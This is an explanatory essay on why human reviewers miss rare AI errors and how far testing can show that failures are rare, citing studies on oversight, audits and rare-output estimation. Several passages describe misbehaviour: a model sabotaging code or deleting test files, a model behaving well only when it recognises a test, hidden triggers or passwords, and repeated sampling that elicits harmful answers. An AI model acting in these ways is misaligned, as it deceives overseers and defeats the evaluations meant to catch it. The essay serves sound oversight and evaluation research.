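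An overseer should be wary of letting an AI system decide what to check. As a precaution, Sterz and colleagues discuss having people judge a case before they see the system's output, so that the output cannot sway their first opinion. In related experiments, making people think for a while before deciding partly reduced the influence of the AI's suggestion, but also made them like the system less.

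Another method gives the person a limited choice. The system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, the person picks one. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which this method made the person and system together more accurate on certain tasks. However, the person can't correct the system when the set leaves out the right answer.

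Automated audits divide the work in a similar way. An automated system can hold 2,100 test conversations in two hours, which no researcher could do, and one person can then read the few dozen that look most suspicious. This works best for faults that are obvious once someone points to them, such as a deleted test file. If a model sabotages a project by writing slightly worse code than it could, the human auditor has to know what better code would have looked like to recognise the fault.

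## Why reviewers miss errors that are rare

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, even errors they would recognise if someone pointed them out. Suppose the bank replaces a model that errs on 5% of applications with one that errs on 0.1%. A loan officer who caught most of the old model's errors may catch fewer than one in five of the new model's, even if she is as able and attentive as before. People also tend to pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails, which further lowers the detection rate (the share of errors caught before they do harm).

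### The threshold for objecting

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether an ambiguous signal is real. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

When the officer reads an application and the model's decision, she forms an impression of how wrong the decision looks, and *x* is the strength of that impression. Some correct decisions look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine, so *x* varies from case to case. In the standard version of the theory, *x* follows a bell curve centred on 0 for correct decisions and on *d*′ for wrong ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres, *d*′, is the officer's sensitivity. Given one wrong and one correct decision, an officer with *d*′ = 2 could pick out the wrong one about 92% of the time.

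She objects when *x* passes a threshold. A low threshold produces false alarms and a high one produces misses. She should object when the expected cost of staying silent is greater than the expected cost of objecting:

P(wrong | *x*) × cost of a miss > P(correct | *x*) × cost of a false alarm

Let *L*(*x*) be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more often wrong decisions give the impression *x* than correct ones do. If *p* is the error rate, the odds that this particular decision is wrong are *L*(*x*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). The rule is then to object when

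*L*(*x*) > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The table applies this rule to 100,000 applications, with *d*′ = 2 and misses 20 times as costly as false alarms.

| | Error rate 5% | Error rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio needed to object | 0.95 | 50 |
| Share of errors missed | 15% | 83% |
| Errors caught | about 4,240 of 5,000 | 17 of 100 |
| False alarms | about 15,700 | about 160 |

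The officer's ability is the same in both columns. If she had kept the old threshold with the new model, she would have caught 85 of the 100 errors, but she would also have challenged about 16,500 correct decisions. The 68 extra catches would save the bank enough to cover the cost of 1,360 false alarms, and she would have raised 12 times that many. Missing 83% of the errors is therefore the best she can do at these costs, though fewer errors get through in total because the new model makes fewer.

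The missed share would fall back to 15% if a miss were about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be realistic where an error can kill someone and a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve. The missed share would also fall to 15% if better evidence doubled *d*′ to 4.

Even a *d*′ of 2 may overstate how well reviewers detect errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made about a quarter of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of these errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which corresponds to a *d*′ of about 1.1. With an error rate of 0.1% and the costs above, a reviewer with that sensitivity would do best to almost never object.

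### What people do when targets are rare

In experiments, people raise their threshold for reporting a target as targets become rarer. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

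*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. A loan officer gets no such feedback, since a bad loan can take years to default, so the laboratory figures may overstate how far her threshold moves.

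The effect also occurs among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. About 1% of all cases in that period had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in normal screening.

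A higher threshold does not fully explain these results. The false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. If the radiologists had been equally good at telling cancers from normal cases in both places, then at a 20% false alarm rate they should have missed about 17% of the cancers in the clinic, but they missed 30%. Part of the gap could be chance, because there were only 50 cancers, and the two settings differed in more than the share of cancers.

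Mind wandering could also be part of the reason reviewers miss rare errors. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the searches, they were asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. However, participants received no feedback, which may have kept their thresholds from changing much and increased the share of the effect attributed to mind wandering. The cause matters to an employer because breaks might help an officer whose mind wanders, but an alert officer should still raise her threshold when errors become rarer.

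People are much worse at detecting things that appear very rarely. In a game with 78 illegal items to look for, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The underlying study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection fell with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. This is discouraging for anyone who reviews an AI system with many different faults, because an error rate of 1% could consist of a hundred kinds of error that each occur in 0.01% of cases.

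### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Research on vigilance, which began with radar operators in the 1940s, found that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on this work to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments appear and disappear. A mammogram or a loan file, by contrast, stays on the screen until the reader moves on.

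Automation complacency means checking a machine too little because it has been reliable. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. It is partly reasonable, since a busy reviewer gains little by rechecking a model that is right 99.9% of the time.

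Bainbridge also warned that operators of automated plants lose skill. They have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest, but they have had little practice because the machine does the routine work. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues found that the more of a job the automation did, the better people performed while it worked and the worse they coped when it failed. The losses were most likely when the automation recommended or chose actions, as the bank's model does when it recommends refusing a loan, rather than only supplying information, as software that copies figures from payslips does.

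Language models may damage skills more than earlier machines did. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) notes that people use these models for reasoning and judgement, the same abilities they need to evaluate the output. The models also state fabrications as fluently as facts, so a reviewer has less evidence that something is wrong, which lowers her *d*′.

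Wrong advice can mislead even experienced people. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which people read mammograms with computer suggestions, some of which were deliberately wrong. Their accuracy was about 80% when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among the most experienced.

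Telling reviewers to be more suspicious can cause other errors. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested how well people detect deception when they can see a model's predictions. The model was right 90% of the time, but the people who saw its predictions were right only 76% of the time.

Paying reviewers to stay alert gets more expensive as the system improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon that reaches this conclusion. As a simple illustration, suppose careful review catches every error, the officer values the effort it takes at £1 per case, and the bank's only sanction is to withhold her pay for a case in which she let an error through. If she doesn't check, she saves £1 and loses her pay only when the model was wrong. To make checking worthwhile, the pay per case must be at least £1 divided by the error rate, which is £20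 at 5% and £1,000 at 0.1%. Rewards for finding rare targets help somewhat, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that how often a target appeared affected people more than the reward for finding it.

### Updates that move the errors

A reviewer who knows which kinds of cases a model gets wrong can check those cases more closely. Suppose the new model errs on 0.1% of applications, and all of these errors involve the 2% of applicants with income from abroad. The error rate within that group is 5%, so an officer who knows this should miss 15% of the errors instead of 83%.

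An update to a model can make a reviewer's knowledge of its errors useless. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues showed that a more accurate model can make the team of person and model less accurate if it fails on cases where the person has learned to trust it. Suppose an old model errs on 10 of 100 applications, and an officer who knows the pattern catches 8 of the errors, so 2 get through. The updated model errs on only 5 applications, but the old one handled all 5 correctly. If the officer catches 1 of these errors, 4 get through.

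Bansal and colleagues measured the compatibility of an update as the share of the old model's correct decisions that the new model also gets right. In the example, this is 85 out of 90, or 94%. A developer can raise compatibility by adding a training penalty for errors on cases the old model got right, though this may make the new model somewhat less accurate. The bank could also warn its officers about the new errors, but only if someone has already found them.

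### Long records and silent omissions

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps and produce long records, in which an error may occur well before it becomes noticeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

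The checkers here were AI agents, and an AI model also annotated the runs. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any in which an agent noticed an error and repaired it. The 88% therefore probably overstates how often agents ignore contradicting evidence. Still, a person who reads only the final result is less able to catch an error than the agents were, because that evidence is in the middle of the record.

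Omissions are even harder to notice. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave language models invented radiology reports that mentioned a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening problem. The models nearly always reported the second problem when asked for all significant findings. When asked instead for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, mentioned the second problem in 8% of cases, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 48%. A doctor who reads only the model's answer sees a competent account of the nodule and has no reason to object. In a small test of 24 scenarios, a separate check with an open-ended instruction recovered every omitted finding.

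### Planting known errors

Airports in many countries insert pictures of guns and explosives into X-rays of real bags, then tell the screener that the threat was a test. They do this mainly to train and monitor screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, students searched 250 displays, 25 of which contained a target. Adding 50 displays with planted targets raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%, and the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

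The benefit was limited to the kind of target the researchers had planted. When people searched for both T and O but only one of the letters was planted, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often. A bank that plants applications with invented salaries may therefore make its officers better at spotting them, but it cannot plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

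Planting errors also takes work, because the bank would need to add about 52 wrong decisions to every 1,000 real ones to raise the error rate its officers see from 0.1% to 5%. If the officers responded only by lowering their threshold for challenging a decision, they would also challenge about 165 of the correct decisions. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets increased false alarms in earlier work by Wolfe's group. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

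Planting errors can measure how well reviewers detect them, even when it doesn't improve detection. Since a bank cannot count the errors that everyone missed, it can plant some and count how many its officers catch. Evans and colleagues suggest using their method this way for quality checks, and none of their radiologists reported recognising a planted case during normal work. This detection rate applies only to errors like the planted ones.

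### Letting the system's doubts direct the review

If a model can identify its doubtful decisions, the bank can concentrate its officers' time on those. In the best case, the doubtful 2% of applications contain all the errors, and the officer again faces an error rate of 5% and misses 15% of the errors. But if the model is confident about half of its errors, so that they fall among the other 98% of applications, an officer using the best thresholds misses about 25% of the errors in the doubtful group and 90% of those in the rest, or 58% overall.

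How well an AI's confidence helps reviewers find its errors depends on the task. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes eight assisted reviews of 115 cases, in which pathologists missed a diagnosis 35 times. In 19 of these misses, the AI was also wrong. Those 19 came from six cases, all of which the AI had rated with low confidence, so a rule that sent low-confidence cases for a second opinion would have flagged them. The same rule would have failed on Xu and colleagues' deception questions, where the model's confidence did not indicate when it was wrong.

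Reviewing some of the AI's confident decisions as well can partly make up for this. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated payment reviews in an American food assistance programme. When staff reviewed only the cases flagged by AI, 21 jurisdictions reached the target error rate, even assuming the AI caught every error of the kinds it could detect. When staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 reached the target with an AI that caught only 60% of those errors. These results come from a simulation with assumed success rates, but they show why better flagging cannot replace reviewing unflagged cases.

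### Judging before seeing the answer

Having reviewers judge each case before they see the AI's result could also catch errors the model makes with high confidence, which review of only low-confidence cases would miss. The pathology study suggests that this can help. In four of the six cases that misled both the AI and the pathologists, pathologists had made the correct diagnosis when they worked without the AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, which would show how often clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one because of the AI.

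People may also stick to their first judgement when they should change it. The experts in *EduPanel* revised only 21% of their ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right, so they mostly avoided being misled but made little use of correct advice. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's ratings first, so we can't tell whether the experts revised so little because they gave their own ratings first.

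Judging first saves the bank no labour because the officer has to decide every case herself. It also produces many disagreements. If she is right in 70% of cases, the model is right in 99.9% and their mistakes are independent, they disagree in about 30% of cases. She is right in only about one in 430 of those disagreements. The bank would need a cheap and reliable way to settle them, such as phoning an employer to confirm a salary.

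## How far testing can show that failures are rare

To support a claim that its model errs on 0.1% of applications, a bank can run the model on 10,000 old applications whose outcomes it knows. If 10 decisions are wrong, the true rate probably lies between about 0.05% and 0.18%, which is precise enough for most planning. But if a failure must almost never happen, a test of this size will usually find none. Finding none still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but a surprisingly weak one.

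### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

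*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, a bank that sees no failures in 3,000 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, it needs about 3 million trials without a failure.

Even a good system will often fail this test. A system that fails once in a million trials on average has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need to fail only about once in 28 million trials.

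Kalra and Paddock (2016), in a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to automated cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles driven, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report came out, the developer with the most automated driving had logged about 1.3 million miles.

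Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same calculation requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury. Rarer harms take more testing to rule out, and the rarest are often the most severe.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Software engineers had met this problem long before. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that nobody could establish the reliability required of some critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they wrote the paper in response to requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine.

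A Bayesian calculation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose an observer starts out thinking every failure rate equally likely, then watches the system run for *t* hours without a failure. The chance that it runs another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting the next 1,000 and about one chance in a million of lasting the next billion. An observer can be more confident than this only by starting with good reasons from outside the test to trust the system.

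Littlewood and Strigini considered other sources of evidence. Engineers can extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as they fix bugs, but the next fix may introduce a new bug. They can also combine redundant components, but the benefit depends on the components failing independently. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 runs would fail together once in 100 million if they were independent. If just 1% of one program's failures coincided with the other's, they would fail together once in a million. Good engineering practice also helps, but nobody knows how to quantify how much. Together, this evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims as strong as required.

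Language models are easier to test than aircraft software in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, which makes 3 million short test conversations practical. But people send these models billions of queries a day, and a failure rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures for every billion queries. Someone also has to judge whether each test answer was a failure.

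### How AI systems break the assumptions

The rule of three assumes independent trials, drawn from the cases the system will actually meet, on a system that stays the same.

Test cases for AI systems often come in families. Suppose a developer writes 3,000 scenarios and has a language model produce 1,000 variants of each. A model that handles one variant well will probably handle the others well too, so the 3 million results contain less information than they appear to. Survey statisticians use this correction as a rough guide:

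effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With ρ = 0.1, the 3 million trials are equivalent to about 30,000 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000.

Real use also differs from the test set. If 1% of the bank's future applicants have a kind of income that never appeared in the tests, the model could fail on all of them, so the bank can't rule out an overall failure rate of 1%, however many tests the model has passed. Much smaller differences can matter too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a harmful request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

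After each update, developers have to start counting trials again, at least for decisions that the new version makes differently. A developer who releases a new version every month would need 3 million new trials a month to keep claiming a failure rate below one in a million. Reusing the old trials takes less work, but if engineers keep fixing the failures those trials reveal, they end up fitting the model to the test, and a clean result becomes weaker evidence that failures are rare.

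Some users look for failures. A prompt that only one user in a million would type by chance becomes a common problem once somebody finds it and posts it online. Users can also trigger a failure just by repeating a question. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

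These counts depend on how accurately the AI judge classified the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false failure for 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the actual judge made far fewer such errors, but when failures are this rare, errors in judging can easily outnumber them.

The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, discuss a model that checks for signs of whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. If it recognises every test, tests without failures are no evidence of how it will behave in use. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might meet in use, then estimating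 the probability of a catastrophic action on inputs drawn from it. That probability would be far too small to measure by counting failures, so the developer would need another way to estimate it.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

One approach is to measure how close a model comes to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a query produces a bad answer, called its elicitation probability. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 would almost certainly pass a single trial, but it is still riskier than a query with a probability of one in a billion.

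Jones and colleagues then extrapolate using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Their method assumes that for large *n*

−log(−log *Q*(*n*)) = *a* × log *n* + *b*

and fits the constants *a* and *b* to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

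Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further factor of ten, to about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst query in a deployment of 100,000 should therefore produce a bad answer about 1.7% of the time.

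The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using Claude models. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling and judging whole answers. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

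Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

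The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and the test and deployment queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in use or attackers who adapt. The method also assumes that the worst failures follow the same trend as the near misses. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a particular password, the ten riskiest queries without the password will not reveal that behavior.

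Measuring small elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling is expensive, and Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with a technique called importance sampling. They alter a model's activations to make an unsafe version of it, sample answers from that version, and correct for the change:

P(harm) ≈ average of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if answer *x* is harmful and 0 if not. The probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give that answer are *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*). If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful and each of these is 5,000 times less likely from the original, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would take 10,000 answers on average to produce one harmful answer, whereas this method can estimate such a probability from 500.

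Angell and colleagues also use extreme-value theory to extend their estimates to unseen queries. Their method needs access to the model's internals, and it can miss a type of harm that the original model sometimes produces if the unsafe version rarely produces it.

### Searching for failures or calculating their probability

Wu and Hilton asked whether a model's internals could be used to estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has found. They gave random sequences of tokens to tiny transformers of one, two and four layers, and treated the choice of one particular next token as the failure. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then tested methods for estimating probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, allowing each method only 65,536 runs.

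Two of the methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the target token more likely, then corrected for having favoured those inputs. The main alternative took each run's activations just before the output and split them into two uncorrelated parts. If the parts are also independent, any first part can occur with any second part, so *n* real runs yield *n*² artificial ones. With 65,536 runs, that would be about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect an event with a probability of one in a billion.

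The search methods were the most accurate, though both types of method did better than ordinary sampling. But many estimates were zero, which the scoring formula could not handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A developer estimating an unknown risk could not make this adjustment.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models with a score that accepts zeros. The search methods often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens and so estimated zero, while the activation method overestimated, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that reaches a rare event in stages:

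P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(failure | last stage)

One way to estimate the probability of a rare event is to split it into more likely steps, so that a one-in-a-billion event becomes nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten. One version of this method searches the space of activations and, at each step, keeps those closest to producing the target token. It was usually more accurate than the older activation method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. A safety auditor who is more concerned about underestimating risk might therefore prefer the older method.

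The errors still varied widely from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates do not certify safety and that nobody has tested whether the results hold for modern, much larger models.

Estimates for leading models have so far been made without examining their internal workings. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used a staged method, based only on prompts and answers, to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long output. It needed as few as 200 queries. But a program assembles the prompts from random numbers and another model's vocabulary, so they look nothing like ordinary requests. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a common yardstick for comparing models, not as failure rates in real use.

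### What readable internals could add

Reading a model can give an auditor a reason to expect a failure outside the tested cases. It revealed the pneumonia model's asthma rule, which was dangerous but looked correct on the test data. It also led Gao and colleagues to predict correctly that long lists would confuse their bracket-closing model. Even an incomplete explanation can be useful, because one trial on the suspected input can confirm the failure. Current tools can already supply such leads, but they do so unreliably in large models.

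Readable internals could also give an auditor reason to believe that untested cases resemble tested ones. The short list of rules for predicting arrests treats all 30-year-olds with two prior offences alike, so an auditor who has seen the prediction for one of them knows it for all. The auditor still needs data to find out how often the prediction is right.

For a neural network, the equivalent would be a circuit that handles every case of some type in the same way. An auditor would need to be very confident that the circuit does this. If it does so for only 99.9% of inputs, the other 0.1% could contain a thousand times as many failures as a target of one in a million allows. Existing descriptions of circuits, such as the account of Chinchilla's letter-choosing heads, are far less reliable than that.

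Wu and Hilton hope to estimate risks without explaining a model completely. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into a number of 256 binary digits. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but if we treat the outputs as random, the probability of that output is one in 2²⁵⁶. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) takes a step towards this with a method that calculates a network's average output from its structure, without running any inputs, and is much more efficient than sampling. So far, the method works for simple networks with random parameters. Trained networks are harder because training creates specific behaviours that an assumption of randomness would miss.

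Failing to find a fault inside a model is also some evidence that the model doesn't have one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden trigger. Clean trials that don't include the trigger leave that chance at 10%. If an inspection of the model's internals that would detect such a trigger half the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%, which is still far too high to support a claim of one in a million.

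## Comparing a system with rare errors and a less accurate one

Few organisations need to show that a failure is rarer than one in a million. A bank choosing between two models wants the one that will do less harm, and rough figures are sometimes enough to identify it. Suppose System A is opaque and errs on 0.1% of applications, while System B is readable and errs on 5%, mostly in ways the bank's officers know well. OpenAI's customers face a similar choice, since GPT-6 Astra broke fewer rules in tests than its predecessor but its written reasoning is harder to follow.

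### Counting the errors that get through

The expected harm from errors that nobody catches is

uncaught harm = *N* × *p* × (1 − *r*) × *h*

where *N* is the number of decisions, *p* the error rate, *r* the detection rate and *h* the average harm per uncaught error. The table applies this to a million decisions by each system. Its miss rates come from the earlier signal-detection example of a loan officer who adjusts her threshold to each error rate, so they are theoretical.

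| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of errors that reviewers miss | 83% | 15.2% |
| Uncaught errors | about 830 | about 7,600 |
| False alarms | about 1,600 | about 157,000 |
| Total cost, if a miss costs as much as 20 false alarms | about 18,000 | about 309,000 |

Counting only uncaught errors, A does less harm unless its errors are on average about nine times as harmful as B's. The low detection rate matters less than it seems to, because even if officers caught none of A's errors, 1,000 would get through, compared with 7,600 for B.

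Counting false alarms increases A's advantage, because officers needlessly challenge 157,000 of B's correct decisions. A's uncaught errors would then have to be about 18 times as harmful as B's to make the totals equal. But if officers knew A's errors were that harmful, they would lower their threshold for objecting and catch more of them. A's errors would then have to be about 48 times as harmful, which is close to the ratio of the two error rates. So it helps reviewers to know how bad a system's failures can be, even if they can't predict where they will occur.

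B could still leave fewer errors than A if its faults were familiar enough for a simple program to catch them. If the program caught 98.4% of them, fewer than 830 would get through, though it would also have to raise few false alarms. A could also leave more errors than B if tests understated its error rate. With the detection rate unchanged, the two systems would leave equal numbers of errors if A erred about nine times as often in use as in tests.

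### Severe errors and shared errors

A low error rate can hide a few very expensive errors. Suppose each uncaught error costs the bank £1,000, except for ten of A's 830, which approve fraudulent loans and cost £1 million each. B's errors then cost £7.6 million in total and A's cost £10.8 million. Because these expensive errors occur about once in 100,000 decisions, a test on 10,000 old applications would probably not include one.

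A very accurate system's remaining errors may be severe, because developers tend to fix common failures first and the rest arise in odd situations that nobody has prepared for. But odd situations are not always dangerous, and developers can also choose to fix the most harmful failures first. Waymo's robotaxis, discussed below, have reduced serious crashes more than minor ones.

A model's errors can also be correlated, because every copy has the same blind spots, whereas loan officers have different ones. Suppose two systems both average 1,000 errors a year. One makes about 1,000 scattered errors every year, while the other makes none in 99 years out of 100 and 100,000 in the remaining year. The second could ruin the bank in that one year, and until then its record would look perfect. If many banks use the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejects may also be unable to get a loan elsewhere.

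However, problems are easier to fix when all the cars share a model. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that Waymo paused freeway trips in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 because of problems with construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix. Waymo could withdraw its whole fleet from these roads at once, but nobody can correct a bad habit in every human driver that quickly.

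### Attackers and wider use

The formula treats errors as accidents, but some people profit from causing them. If fraudsters learn that a certain phrase in an employer's letter makes A approve a loan, they will use it. If 1% of applications contained the phrase and A approved them all, A would make nearly 11,000 errors in a million decisions. If officers still missed 83% of the errors, they would let about 9,100 through, more than B's 7,600. The officers might notice the repeated phrase, but only after some of the loans had been paid out.

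Attackers can exploit a readable system too, because anyone who sees its short list of rules knows which false salary to enter. Fraudsters learn less from looking at an opaque model, but they can still find its weaknesses by trial and error if they are able to apply repeatedly.

High accuracy also encourages people to use a system more and check it less. Suppose the bank replaces B with A, stops reviewing decisions and starts offering instant small loans, so that the number of decisions rises from one million to ten million:

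10,000,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 10,000 uncaught errors

The error rate has fallen by a factor of 50, but uncaught errors have risen by about 30%. At £1,000 per uncaught error, the bank's loss rises from £7.6 million to £10 million.

Whether this is worse depends on what would have happened to the other nine million applications, which the error rates alone don't show. If B had decided them with the old level of review, it would have let through about 69,000 more errors, so A's wider use reduces harm. If nobody would have offered those loans, the harm is new, and the bank has to weigh it against the benefit to the borrowers.

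### London on accuracy in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should not choose a less accurate system just because they can follow its reasoning. Engineers can explain why a bridge stands because they know almost all the relevant causes, but doctors know much less about the causes relevant to their work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain.

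Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" without concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy. He would restrict each system to tasks on which testing has proved it accurate, and run trials that compare its effect on patients with that of ordinary care.

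Like Caruana, London thinks the pneumonia model becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who needs intensive care. But he attributes the danger to the lack of validation for that task, and does not think the case shows that models need to be readable.

He is right that the task needs its own validation, but a trial in which the model decided whom to send home might have exposed the problem only after asthmatics had died. Caruana and colleagues found it by looking at a graph. A trial could also miss a similar error that affected a small group of patients.

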